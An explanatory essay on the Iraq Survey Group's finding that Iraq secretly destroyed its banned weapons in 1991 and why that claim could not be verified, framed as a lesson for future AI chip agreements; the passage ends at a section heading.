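# The Iraq Survey Group's finding that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991, and its meaning for AI chip agreements

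## What Iraq was required to do in 1991 and what it did

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the US-led body that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. Iraq had claimed this since March 1992, but UN inspectors could not confirm it. The United States and others took the gaps in Iraq's account as signs of hidden stocks, and those supposed stocks became the public justification for the war.

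The conclusion appears in the ISG's Comprehensive Report of 30 September 2004, usually called the Duelfer report after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. He wrote it as Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI). The Special Advisor to the DCI (2004) judged in the chemical chapter that Iraq "unilaterally destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991", apart from a small number of old munitions. "Unilaterally" here means without the international supervision that the UN required. Six days later Duelfer told a US Senate committee that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

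A similar problem could arise wherever a state has to account for things it once owned. One example is a chip agreement, under which states would limit or monitor AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. A state could comply with such an agreement and still be unable to account for every chip. Iraq's experience is a warning about what might follow, but Iraq was not innocent, and how far the warning applies to other states depends on the details of what Iraq did.

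### The duties under Resolution 687

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early the next year. Outsiders knew that Iraq had chemical weapons because it had used them. According to the Duelfer report, Iraq used more than 100,000 chemical munitions against Iranian forces and its own Kurdish population during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Outsiders knew much less about the size of the arsenal, or whether Iraq also had biological or nuclear weapons.

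The UN Security Council set its ceasefire terms in *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April by twelve votes to one with two abstentions. Iraq had fifteen days to submit a declaration of the locations, amounts and types of everything the Council had banned. The ban covered all chemical and biological weapons, the agents that fill them, the plants and laboratories used to develop and make them, and ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had to hand the chemical and biological items over to inspectors for destruction, but it could destroy the missiles itself under their supervision. Similar rules covered nuclear material, and Iraq also had to accept long-term monitoring so that it could not rebuild.

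The Council did not explain why the destruction had to be supervised, but two parts of the text make its reasons fairly plain. The preamble refers to the need "to be assured of Iraq's peaceful intentions", and paragraph 22 ties the end of the embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, to the Council's agreement that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Iraq therefore had to do more than destroy the weapons, because the Council's members needed evidence before they could agree that the weapons were gone.

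An inspector who watches a shell being destroyed can subtract it from the declared total, but this is much harder for one who arrives a year later and finds a pit of scrap metal. Under Resolution 687, Iraq had to prove the destruction to get the embargo lifted. Yet its government seems not to have expected to need proof, or at least later said it had not. In a letter of November 1997, quoted in an UNSCOM briefing on the site of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq explained that it had kept no written or visual records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

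### The inspection bodies

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. It assigned the nuclear inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. UNSCOM was the senior partner because only it could authorise an inspection at a site that Iraq had not declared, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*.

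Resolution 687 left the inspectors' exact rights open. UN officials drafted them in May 1991, and Iraq at first rejected the draft as an infringement of its sovereignty. It accepted the draft on 14 May under heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. According to Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, inspectors could now visit declared and undeclared sites without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse them. They could also take documents, photographs and samples and interview staff. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice.

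UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before a US and British bombing campaign, and never went back. A year later the Council set up a successor, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, who had earlier led the IAEA. Iraq kept UNMOVIC's inspectors out until November 2002, and their inspections ended in March 2003.

Unlike the UN teams, the ISG answered to the governments that had invaded Iraq, and its staff were American, British and Australian. After the regime fell, it could also question ministers and weapons scientists, some of them in detention, which no UN team had been able to do.

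### From the first declaration to the secret destruction

Iraq met its first deadline. On 18 April 1991, the fifteenth day, it declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and stated that it had no biological weapons programme. It submitted a revised declaration on 16 May that listed more chemical weapons, according to the United Nations' chronology of UNSCOM's work.

Iraq deliberately left a great deal out of both versions. According to the Duelfer report, Iraqi leaders had decided in early April to hide significant parts of the chemical programme, including weapons, because they expected the inspections to be ineffective and soon over. UNSCOM reached a similar view from its own evidence. Its January 1999 report, as summarised by the UK's Iraq Inquiry, described a high-level committee that chose to hand over only some of the weapons, especially the least modern, and to keep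 the means of reviving the programmes. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies briefing estimates that Iraq held back about two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

The inspectors proved more persistent than Iraq had expected. UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June. Two weeks later, a nuclear team under David Kay went looking for calutrons, giant electromagnets that can enrich uranium for bombs. Iraqi guards blocked the team at two sites and fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads as the equipment left by road. The team still came away with video and photographs. On 28 June, the President of the Security Council deplored the denial of access and asked for a high-level mission to go to Baghdad at once.

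Several senior Iraqi officials later told the ISG that this confrontation prompted the decision to destroy the hidden weapons. The fullest account comes from Mahmud Faraj Bilal, a scientist and former deputy head of the chemical weapons programme. He said that at the end of June a senior official, Amir Rashid, ordered him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal said this was impossible, Rashid told him to draw on the air force and the missile force. Bilal then gathered his old colleagues and went to the sites to begin the destruction. They did most of it in July, and the ISG judged that Iraq had finished destroying its chemical stockpile by the end of the year. Other sources support parts of this story, but the Duelfer report acknowledges that its heavy reliance on Bilal is a weakness.

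Chemical inspectors had been working in Iraq since early June, and UNSCOM started its first missile inspection on 30 June, at about the time Bilal received his order. The people whose job was to witness the destruction were therefore already in the country, but calling them in would have meant admitting that the April declaration was false, and Iraq was not ready to do that. In the opening message of the Duelfer report, Duelfer calls the destruction "a tactical retreat" and says the aim was to do enough to argue that Iraq had complied, while keeping some production capacity that could pass as civilian and admitting nothing about biological weapons.

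Iraq went on denying that it had weapons even as it destroyed them. On 2 August it told the first biological inspection team that it had done only research "for defensive military purposes". On 15 August the Council responded to the summer's obstruction with Resolution 707, which demanded full, final and complete disclosure without further delay. In September, Iraqi officials held an IAEA team in a car park for four days to stop it from leaving with documents on the nuclear weapons programme. In October, Iraq declared the UN's plans for long-term monitoring unlawful.

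### The admission of March 1992

On 19 March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that its declarations had left out 89 ballistic missiles, along with chemical weapons and related material, and that it had destroyed most of them in the summer of 1991. The ISG found twelve years later that this was broadly true.

The admission covered only missiles and chemical munitions. Iraq continued to hide its biological weapons and the fact that it had destroyed them. In May 1992 it submitted what it called a full, final and complete disclosure, in which it again described its biological programme as purely defensive. It maintained this until July 1995, when it admitted having had an offensive programme but denied putting the agents into weapons. It admitted doing so the following month, after Hussein Kamel, who had run all its weapons programmes, defected.

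In the spring of 1992, inspectors therefore had a new declaration that was mostly true, from a government that had just admitted its previous one was false. They could not tell from the document alone which parts to believe.

### Three questions about Iraq's conduct

Whether Iraq still held banned weapons, whether it obeyed Resolution 687, and whether it told the truth are separate questions, though much of the argument about Iraq conflates them. The answers differ, and they changed at different times.

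The ISG judged that Iraq held hardly any banned weapons after 1991. The Council had banned more than weapons, however, and Iraq kept key documents and equipment from its chemical programme. It also kept Al Hakam, its main plant for producing biological agents, and told inspectors that the plant made pesticide and animal feed. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996, the year after Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme. It would therefore be wrong to say that Iraq "had nothing" in 1992, though it probably had almost no weapons.

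Iraq did not comply with its obligations, even in how it destroyed the weapons. The United Nations chronology describes the events of summer 1991 as a violation of Resolution 687. The Council wanted the weapons gone, and Iraq destroyed them. This is a partial defense in the case of the missiles, which Iraq was supposed to destroy itself, though in front of witnesses. But the Council needed a sound basis for agreeing that Iraq had finished, and Iraq removed the best one available by destroying the weapons without witnesses.

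Truthfulness is the hardest of the three to judge in a single word, because Iraq could get details wrong even when it was right about the main point. It told UNSCOM that it had destroyed certain missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991, but aerial photographs from that time showed no such activity. According to the briefing at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq then moved the date to October, after coaching its witnesses in the false version for six years. Iraq also denied ever having put the nerve agent VX into weapons, but the ISG found that it had dropped three VX bombs on Iran in 1988. That lie was about the past, and it gave inspectors very little evidence about whether any VX remained.

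| Date | Did Iraq hold banned weapons? | Did it obey Resolution 687? | Did it tell the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 1991 | Yes, many | No: it held weapons back | No |
| End of 1991 | Almost none | No: it destroyed weapons without supervision | No |
| End of March 1992 | Almost none | No: it still hid the biological programme | Broadly, on missiles and chemical munitions; no, on biological weapons |
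| Mid-1996 | Almost none | No: it refused inspectors access to sites | More fully, with false details and gaps |

The first column changes little after 1991, but nobody outside the regime could see what it records. Inspectors repeatedly caught Iraq blocking gates or making claims that photographs contradicted. They could only infer whether weapons remained, and much of their evidence was Iraq's record of obstruction and lying.

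### Chronology to 2004

The entries up to 1996 mostly follow the United Nations chronology, and the later ones draw largely on the Duelfer report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait; the Security Council imposes sanctions. |
| 28 February 1991 | Fighting in the Gulf War stops. |
| 3 April 1991 | The Council adopts Resolution 687; Iraq accepts it three days later. |
| 18 April 1991 | Iraq submits an incomplete first declaration. |
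| 23–28 June 1991 | Iraqi personnel fire warning shots at inspectors who are pursuing nuclear equipment. |
| July 1991 | Iraq secretly destroys most of its hidden weapons. |
| 19 March 1992 | Iraq admits to the hidden missiles and chemical weapons and says that it has destroyed most of them. |
| July 1992 – June 1994 | UNSCOM destroys large quantities of Iraq's chemical weapons, agents and production equipment. |
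| July–August 1995 | Iraq admits to an offensive biological programme, then to biological weapons. |
| May–June 1996 | UNSCOM supervises the destruction of Al Hakam. |
| December 1998 | Inspectors leave; the United States and the United Kingdom bomb Iraq. |
| December 1999 | The Council adopts Resolution 1284, which creates UNMOVIC. |
| November 2002 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA begin inspections in Iraq. |
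| March 2003 | Inspections end and the US-led invasion begins. |
| 30 September 2004 | The ISG issues the Duelfer report. |

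## How the Iraq Survey Group tested the claims and what it found

The search for Iraq's weapons began during the invasion in March 2003. US planners expected Iraqi forces to have chemical weapons and possibly to use them, so they sent a special military unit behind the advancing troops with a list of suspected sites. The unit moved quickly from site to site as coalition forces captured them, and it found no stocks of banned weapons.

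At a Pentagon conference in September 2002, former UN inspectors said that the best way to find weapons was to investigate with the help of Iraqis, according to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal. The coalition instead rushed through sites. It had too few troops to guard the places the unit had checked, and looters often destroyed them once the unit moved on. Soldiers ignored some documents and gathered others haphazardly, and both the regime and coalition forces burned papers. The Special Advisor to the DCI wrote that the early approach and the looting together lost "a great amount of potentially very valuable information".

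The US government set up the ISG in May 2003 to work more systematically, under the command of Major General Keith Dayton. David Kay became its special adviser in June, according to the National Security Archive. Kay had led the nuclear team that faced warning shots in 1991.

At first the ISG also visited suspected sites, starting from a pre-war list of more than 500. When it found no weapons there, it began to ask what had happened to them. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, Kay reported in October 2003 that the group had found remnants of weapons programmes, including a secret network of laboratories, but no weapons and no evidence of active programmes. He concluded that there was no stockpile, left Iraq that December and resigned the next month.

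On 28 January 2004 Kay told the Senate Armed Services Committee that almost everyone, himself included, had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. He thought it highly unlikely that Iraq had held large stockpiles, though he also said that it had clearly violated the Security Council's demands. The missing stockpiles were therefore no longer news when Kay's successor, Duelfer, reported eight months later. Duelfer had broadened the group's task to include explaining why Saddam Hussein had chosen at different times to build banned weapons, use them or get rid of them.

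### Sites, documents, witnesses and money

Duelfer presented his conclusions at a hearing on 6 October 2004, which the Senate Armed Services Committee published as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). Senator Carl Levin, the committee's senior Democrat, said the ISG had some 1,750 employees and had visited 1,200 suspected weapons sites. That headcount overstates the group's expertise. Duelfer's figure of about 1,600 included contractors who handled housing and meals, and only 15 to 20 staff at any one time were specialists in Iraq's weapons programmes. Several of those specialists had inspected Iraq for the UN.

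ISG teams visited factories, laboratories and ammunition depots, and searched lakes and rivers with underwater sensors. A British and an American laboratory tested suspicious materials. At the place where Iraq said it had destroyed its biological bombs, the ISG continued the digging that UN inspectors had begun. It also received tips about hidden weapons almost every week. Duelfer wrote that the tips were almost never useful and that many came from people who made up stories in the hope of a reward.

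More than 900 people at a centre in Qatar scanned, summarised and translated captured documents, and by September 2004 the database held about 36 million pages. Linguists had examined roughly a third of these, including everything that looked directly relevant. The group had just received another 20,000 boxes, containing about as much material again, so its report drew on perhaps a sixth of the pages it had. Some of the documents that looked most interesting turned out to be forgeries.

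The ISG interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, which became its most important source. The coalition held the most senior people at Camp Cropper, a detention site at Baghdad airport. Analysts questioned them repeatedly and gave some of them written assignments. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, answered several rounds of written questions. Where they could, analysts compared one man's account with another's, or with the files. Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan, for example, gave details of corruption in the oil trade after interrogators showed him a captured document that recorded his part in it.

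US forces captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December 2003. After some initial questioning, the FBI assigned him a single interrogator, an Arab-American agent who had investigated murders. The two men talked for several hours a day over several months. The agent could not offer Saddam a deal, but Saddam cared about his place in history and knew that his former ministers would describe his rule in ways that suited themselves. According to Duelfer, Saddam had small moments of candour during conversations on unrelated subjects.

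The ISG also examined Iraq's finances. The Oil Ministry's records had survived the war in good order, and because sanctions limited Iraq's income, its spending showed its priorities. From the early 1990s until 2003, the regime raised more than $11 billion outside UN-approved channels. Duelfer told the senators that funding for the Military Industrial Commission, the state body that had run many of the old weapons programmes, rose from about $7.8 million in 1998 to $350 million in 2001.

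Those figures look incriminating, but the same records also provided evidence in Iraq's favour. The ISG traced the network Iraq used to buy goods prohibited by sanctions, and found that it had brought in laboratory equipment and missile parts. It found no evidence that Iraq had used the network to buy the raw materials for chemical weapons in bulk. If Iraq had restarted large-scale production, its purchases of those materials should have left similar traces. This is some of the better evidence that production had not resumed, because it does not depend on what detainees said.

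### What the group could not check

The ISG often learned less than the UN inspectors had, even though it was backed by an occupying army and they had sometimes had to argue with guards at the gate. The Special Advisor to the DCI wrote that the ISG's ability to gather information was "in most ways more limited" than that of the UN inspectors.

One reason was that looters had removed or ruined the equipment at most of the sites the UN had monitored, and often only a concrete slab remained where a plant or laboratory had stood. Travel was also dangerous. From about November 2003 investigators needed armoured cars and military escorts, and an explosion in April 2004 killed two soldiers who were protecting an inspection. Few analysts wanted to stay in such conditions. Many left after a couple of months, just as they had begun to understand their subject, and only the chaplain served from the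 group's creation until the drafting of its report. The analysts who replaced those who left asked the same detainees the same questions.

Iraqis who helped the ISG risked revenge from supporters of the old regime, and those who had worked in the weapons programmes feared that the coalition would imprison them. American officials added to this fear by suggesting in public that weapons technicians might stand trial. After that, according to Duelfer, people who had been willing to talk began to avoid the group.

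The detainees at Camp Cropper could mix freely and discuss what interrogators had asked them. The ISG acknowledged in *Regime Strategic Intent*, the opening chapter of the Duelfer report, that many detainees repeated what it already knew or blamed people who were dead, abroad or otherwise unable to contradict them. Most interrogators were not experts on Iraq or its weapons, so specialists sat in when they could. Even an honest witness might not know the answer, since many very senior Iraqis had not known before the war whether their country possessed banned weapons.

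Saddam gave few written orders on sensitive subjects. He let his subordinates argue, often without saying what he thought, and those who lasted could guess what he wanted. Duelfer therefore warned his analysts not to infer anything from a missing document. He also accepted that they might not recognise evidence when they saw it. Where the group said it had found no evidence, he thought it might be more accurate to say that it had "recognized no evidence".

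Chemical shells and rockets can look much like conventional ones, and Iraq had huge quantities of conventional ones scattered around the country. The ISG could not examine them all, so it concentrated on the sites where chemical weapons seemed most likely to be.

These weaknesses are less damaging because they did not all favour the ISG's conclusion. A scientist who feared prosecution had reason to say that no weapons existed, but there was also strong pressure to find them. The governments that ran the ISG had gone to war over the weapons and would have been glad to find some. Iraqis who knew of a real cache could hope for a reward, but most of the people who came forward had nothing of value to offer. The Special Advisor to the DCI wrote in a March 2005 note that the ISG had questioned so many people from the programmes that someone would probably have given a concrete sign of any surviving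 capability.

Duelfer also seems to have worked independently. He wrote that his only instruction from George Tenet, then the Director of Central Intelligence, was to find the truth. He presented the report as his own judgement rather than the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies. His word alone would be weak evidence of independence, but the report also embarrassed the government that had paid for it.

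### The findings for each class of weapon

The ISG's confidence varied by type of weapon. It stated without qualification that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991. It presented its conclusion on chemical weapons as a judgement. It was more cautious about biological weapons, writing that Iraq "appears to have destroyed" its hidden weapons and "probably destroyed" its bulk agent.

The ISG judged that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile, and saw "no credible indications" that Iraq made chemical munitions afterwards. It found no plant set up to produce chemical agents or their main ingredients, and it found plausible innocent explanations at the depots analysts had suspected before the war. At a few military depots it found hardware that might have been for experimental chemical rounds, but it could not establish what the work was or when it took place.

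Two other pieces of evidence support the chemical finding. UNMOVIC (2004), which worked from the UN's records, reported no evidence that Iraq had filled any chemical munitions after the Council adopted Resolution 687. The ISG also heard that Saddam's son Uday, who led a militia, had tried to obtain chemical weapons for use against the 2003 invasion, but it found no sign that he got any. Uday would have been well placed to know about a secret reserve, and the regime had reason to use one because it was about to fall.

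Iraq's long-range missiles were mostly Scuds bought from the Soviet Union, some of which it had modified to fly further. It had received 819 Scuds, and it kept some hidden until late 1991. The ISG found no evidence that any remained after that. It relied mainly on interviews, supported by some documents, and wrote only that these sources "suggest" Iraq kept none.

The nuclear finding was the firmest. The ISG found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991, and it judged that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily declined. Duelfer told the Senate committee that a nuclear programme needs thousands of skilled people and large industrial plants. Such a programme is therefore hard to hide and hard to keep ready. Iraq forbade its nuclear scientists to leave the country and gave many of them other state jobs, but their expertise faded anyway. Two scientists, apparently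 on their own initiative, had kept documents and technology from the uranium work in the hope that it would resume.

Biological weapons left the most doubt. Iraq declared that it had 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agent, and that it had destroyed them all. The ISG judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the bombs and all 25 warheads. That leaves up to 25 bombs unaccounted for, and digging at the destruction site produced no trace of them. Those bombs may never have existed, because the ISG considered the evidence for the figure of 157 uncertain. It thought that any surviving bomb would probably contain only degraded agent by 2004.

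The ISG had no clear account of what happened to the agent that Iraq had stored in bulk. Staff at the Al Hakam plant said they had destroyed it in mid-1991, but admitted concealing details of how they moved and destroyed it. Iraq also had seed stocks, small samples of organisms from which a programme could start again. Rihab Taha, who had run the work on bacteria, said she destroyed hers in early 1992, but the ISG could not verify this. Another official kept some until 2003, when the ISG recovered them.

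The table sets Iraq's claims against these findings.

| Item | Iraq's claim | The ISG's finding | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chemical munitions | Mostly destroyed in summer 1991 | Judged destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of later production | The ISG could not search all of Iraq's ammunition, and old munitions kept turning up |
| Hidden Scud-type missiles | Destroyed by late 1991 | No evidence that Iraq kept any | The evidence was mainly interviews |
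| Nuclear programme | Iraq had met the UN's demands | Ended in 1991; no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it | Little; two scientists had kept documents and technology |
| Biological bombs and warheads | 157 bombs and 25 warheads, all destroyed | At least 132 bombs and all 25 warheads destroyed | Up to 25 bombs, if the original figure was right |
| Bulk biological agent | Destroyed in mid-1991 | Probably destroyed | No clear account of how |
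| Biological seed stocks | Taha said she destroyed hers in early 1992 | One official kept some until 2003 | The ISG could not verify Taha's account |

The biological entries suggest that inspection may not fully settle such questions. By 2004 the ISG could dig where it liked and question the scientists who had done the work, and Iraq no longer had a government that could obstruct it, but the ISG still could not account for every bomb. UNSCOM had struggled with similar gaps under much worse conditions.

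### Why the claim was only largely true

These findings show that Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991, but not that it disarmed that year. The ISG judged that for years after destroying the weapons, Iraq still meant to preserve its biological programme. Between 1992 and 1994, Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam under the plant's civilian cover. According to the ISG, the regime gave up the programme only in late 1995, when the economy was close to collapse and discovery of the work would have ruined its chances of escaping sanctions. The British government later accepted that Iraq was "effectively free from WMD" (weapons of mass destruction) by the mid-1990s, according to draft press lines that the Iraq Inquiry published.

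Iraq also knowingly gave the UN false information about its bulk biological agent until the 2003 war, and the people responsible admitted this only several months after the fighting. If the ISG was right that Iraq had probably destroyed the agent, this was another false account of destruction that had really taken place.

From 1991 to 2003, Iraq's intelligence service ran laboratories that it never declared to the UN, where staff tested chemicals and poisons, mainly for intelligence operations. A small team developed poisons for assassinations and carried out experiments that killed people, apparently until the mid-1990s. Neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew that the biological laboratories existed. The ISG found no evidence that scientists there made chemical or biological agents for military use, although sources told it that one section had been planning to make several chemical agents. Looters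 or the regime had cleared many of the sites before the ISG arrived, so it could not determine the full extent of the work. People who suspected Iraq of running hidden laboratories were therefore right, but the ISG could establish only that the laboratories had worked on poisons for the intelligence service.

Missiles were a clearer breach. Short-range missiles were still legal, so Iraq could keep its engineers in practice and its factories open. After the inspectors left in 1998, missile development sped up and went past the 150-kilometre range limit. Iraq gave the army a new missile, the Al Samud II, and declared it to the UN in December 2002. After an expert panel examined the missile in February 2003, the UN ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq had destroyed only some of the missiles when the inspectors withdrew in March.

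The ISG also found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges between 400 and 1,000 kilometres, and for a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. None reached production. Iraq had imported at least 380 engines that it was not allowed to use in ballistic missiles, more than it seemed to need for the Al Samud II. Iraq did have a forbidden missile in service in 2003, the Al Samud II, although it had declared it.

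### Saddam Hussein's intentions

The ISG concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his banned weapons. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, his main goal after 1991, apart from survival, was to end sanctions, and he meant to keep the ability to make the weapons again afterwards. He planned to concentrate on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, with nuclear weapons as a longer-term ambition. He wanted these weapons chiefly because of Iran. He believed that missiles and chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war against Iran, and that chemical and biological weapons had deterred the United States from advancing on Baghdad in 1991.

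The evidence that Saddam intended to revive the programmes is weaker than the evidence that the weapons were gone. The ISG found no written plan to revive them and no group of officials assigned to write one. It relied mostly on what Saddam's subordinates said they had understood from long acquaintance with him and his occasional firm remarks. Most senior officials and scientists told the ISG that they expected the programmes to resume when sanctions ended. Saddam had talked about India and Pakistan, which had acquired nuclear weapons and got away with it. The Washington Times (2005) reported from a later addendum that he had asked his specialists how long they would need to restart chemical weapons production.

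Duelfer argued that one should not expect a written plan from a government like Saddam's. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion hard to test, because the lack of a document could never count against it. Spending and construction are a partial check. The ISG judged that by 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. A former expert told it that nerve agent would take up to two years, if Iraq could import the ingredients. But Duelfer told the senators that this capacity was partly a natural result of rebuilding a chemical industry, and that he had found no explicit order from Saddam about it. The ISG said it would not be able to determine whether Iraq had organised its chemical research with weapons in mind.

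For the period from the mid-1990s on, the ISG found signs of continuing interest in chemical and nuclear weapons, but "a complete absence of discussion or even interest" in biological weapons at the presidential level. Saddam may also have been open to a bargain. Duelfer recalled that senior Iraqis approached Washington several times in the 1990s, in some cases through him, and suggested in informal talks that Iraq might give up its weapons ambitions in return for a security relationship with the United States. Nobody tested the offer, so it is impossible to say how serious it was.

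The finding on intentions mattered politically as soon as it came out. At the hearing in October 2004, the committee's Republican chairman, John Warner, listed Saddam's "strategic intention" first among the things the ISG had shown. He also said that Saddam had "ongoing WMD research programs", which is hard to reconcile with the ISG's judgement that relevant biological research after 1996 was not connected to a weapons programme. Levin answered that the United States had not gone to war because of what Saddam might want in future. The administration had told the public, incorrectly, that Iraq already had stockpiles.

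Levin was right to distinguish between hoping to rearm one day and holding weapons now. For a decade, Iraq had a reason to hold none, because it feared losing its chance to escape sanctions. But Warner also had a point. If the ISG read Saddam correctly, the end of sanctions would have removed much of that reason, so the absence of weapons in 2003 did not guarantee that Iraq would still have none in 2010.

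### The addenda of 2005

The group kept working for some months after the Duelfer report came out, but insurgent attacks stopped its site visits in November 2004. A suicide bomber attacked a convoy carrying Duelfer and his deputy, and killed two of the soldiers guarding it. The US government published a revised edition of the report with six addenda on 25 April 2005, with a note Duelfer had written in March.

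In one addendum, the ISG examined the theory that Iraq had sent its weapons abroad before the war, probably to Syria. It had said in September 2004 that it could not give a firm view, but it now judged an official transfer of banned material to Syria "unlikely", and it had found nothing to support the idea when it questioned Iraqis. But violence had cut the investigation short, and the group wrote, in a passage quoted by Fox News, that it was "unable to rule out unofficial movement of limited WMD-related materials".

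Newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the same text. Arms Control Wonk's *Iraqi WMD Move Themselves, Maybe to Syria* (2005), a blog post, compared two of the headlines. One paper reported that the CIA could not rule out that weapons had been moved to Syria, and another that the report had found no evidence that Syria hid Iraqi arms. Each headline was defensible, but the post complained that both left out the ISG's distinction between a transfer by the state, which the ISG thought unlikely, and small-scale smuggling, which it had not been able to investigate properly.

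Other addenda covered the detainees, the Military Industrial Commission and the risk that Iraqi scientists might work for terrorists or hostile governments. None changed the central conclusions. Kerr wrote in *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain*, an Arms Control Association article, that the new material still supported the finding that Iraq had neither banned weapons nor active programmes to make them. Duelfer said he was confident in the overall picture. He expected any surprise to involve biological weapons, because a biological programme needs few people and small facilities, but he thought it very unlikely that the ISG had missed a mobile production system. The group had already concluded that two trailers captured in 2003, which some had taken for mobile weapons laboratories, were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

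He also wrote that certain detainees were "overdue for release". Many detainees were held only because of their part in the weapons programmes, and some had helped the investigation a great deal.

### The old chemical munitions

Coalition forces did find chemical weapons in Iraq after the invasion. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Detailed Preliminary Assessment of Chemical Weapons Findings*, an annex to the Duelfer report, the group had recovered 53 chemical munitions since May 2004. All appeared to predate the 1991 war. One was an artillery shell that insurgents had tried to use as an improvised bomb, possibly without knowing that it contained the nerve agent sarin.

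In one of its 2005 addenda, the ISG wrote that it expected small numbers of such weapons to keep appearing. But by 2006 coalition forces had recovered at least 501, according to the National Ground Intelligence Center (2006), a US Army intelligence body. Of these, 448 were rocket warheads, many of them containing sarin. National Review published a summary of declassified points, which described the mustard and sarin as degraded and said that more old munitions probably remained. The finds continued until US forces left in 2011. In 2014 The New York Times put the total at roughly 5,000 and reported that the military had kept many of the discoveries secret, along with the injuries some of them caused to soldiers.

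The higher total means the Duelfer report needs correcting. In its key findings, the ISG allowed for "a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions", but the total was several thousand. The report's account of what happened to Iraq's chemical weapons was therefore less complete than it seemed in 2004. Some of these munitions could also still hurt people, whatever their military value.

The recovered weapons were made before 1991, so they do not show that Iraq had resumed production. They also do not amount to the arsenal that the US government described before the 2003 war, which was supposed to be ready for use and growing. Iraq had most likely lost track of them or left them behind. UNMOVIC recorded that Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment delivered about 25,000 filled munitions from its earlier production to the armed forces shortly before the 1991 war. An army that dispersed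 that many weapons, then went through heavy bombing and a chaotic retreat, could easily have mislaid some among its ordinary ammunition. The number recovered does not rule out that officials knew where a few of them were.

Resolution 687 made no exception for weapons that Iraq had forgotten, and outsiders would have had difficulty telling them apart from hidden ones. If UN inspectors had found 448 rocket warheads in 2002, many of them filled with sarin, few governments would have believed that Iraq had forgotten them.

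## Why a true claim could not be checked

When Iraq destroyed its hidden weapons in secret, it also destroyed most of the evidence that they were gone. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who became UNSCOM's chairman in 1997, told the Security Council how much of the arsenal this affected. The table gives his figures from *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998) and the shares calculated from them. "Special" warheads are those made to carry chemical or biological agents.

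| Type | Declared to UNSCOM | Kept back | Share kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 | 64% |
| Conventional warheads | 18 | 83 | 82% |
| Special warheads | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 | 64% |
| Chemical munitions, empty and filled | 38,000 | 46,000 | 55% |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All | 100% |

The chemical share was less serious than it sounds. UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, an annex to its report of January 1999, lists only 29,662 munitions that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. Iraq also said it had converted 15,616 empty artillery shells to conventional use in 1993 and 1994, which probably explains most of the difference from Butler's 46,000. Only 854 of the 29,662 munitions were filled, whereas inspectors had watched the destruction of almost 22,000 filled munitions. The 29,662 did, however,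 include several hundred of Iraq's most advanced bombs and missile warheads.

### How the evidence disappeared

Iraq blew up missiles and warheads and buried the remains in the desert. It melted other items in foundries and sent the ingots to scrap yards. It threw parts for missile-guidance gyroscopes into rivers and canals. According to Butler, Iraq disposed of its missile-building equipment in ways meant to stop UNSCOM from finding or counting it.

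The inspectors had few independent images of what happened that July. The U-2, a high-altitude American aircraft that photographed Iraq for UNSCOM, began regular flights in September 1991, according to Tucker. UNSCOM obtained some earlier aerial photographs, but these tended to raise new questions. For example, Iraq produced a document to support its claim that it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but a photograph of the site on that day showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. Iraq's account was wrong about the date or the place, but the photograph could not show whether the warheads still existed.

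Iraq also tampered with the remains. After its admission in March 1992, it dug up and melted parts it had buried, and it planted pieces of conventional warheads where it claimed to have destroyed special ones. When inspectors found too few fragments at a site, they could no longer tell whether Iraq had destroyed fewer weapons there than it claimed or had removed some of the fragments.

Iraq exaggerated when it said it had kept no records of the destruction. It gave UNSCOM documents on the destruction of 527 chemical bombs and an inventory of the destroyed missiles. But these papers covered only part of what Iraq had destroyed, and they came from the government whose honesty was in question.

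### The material balance

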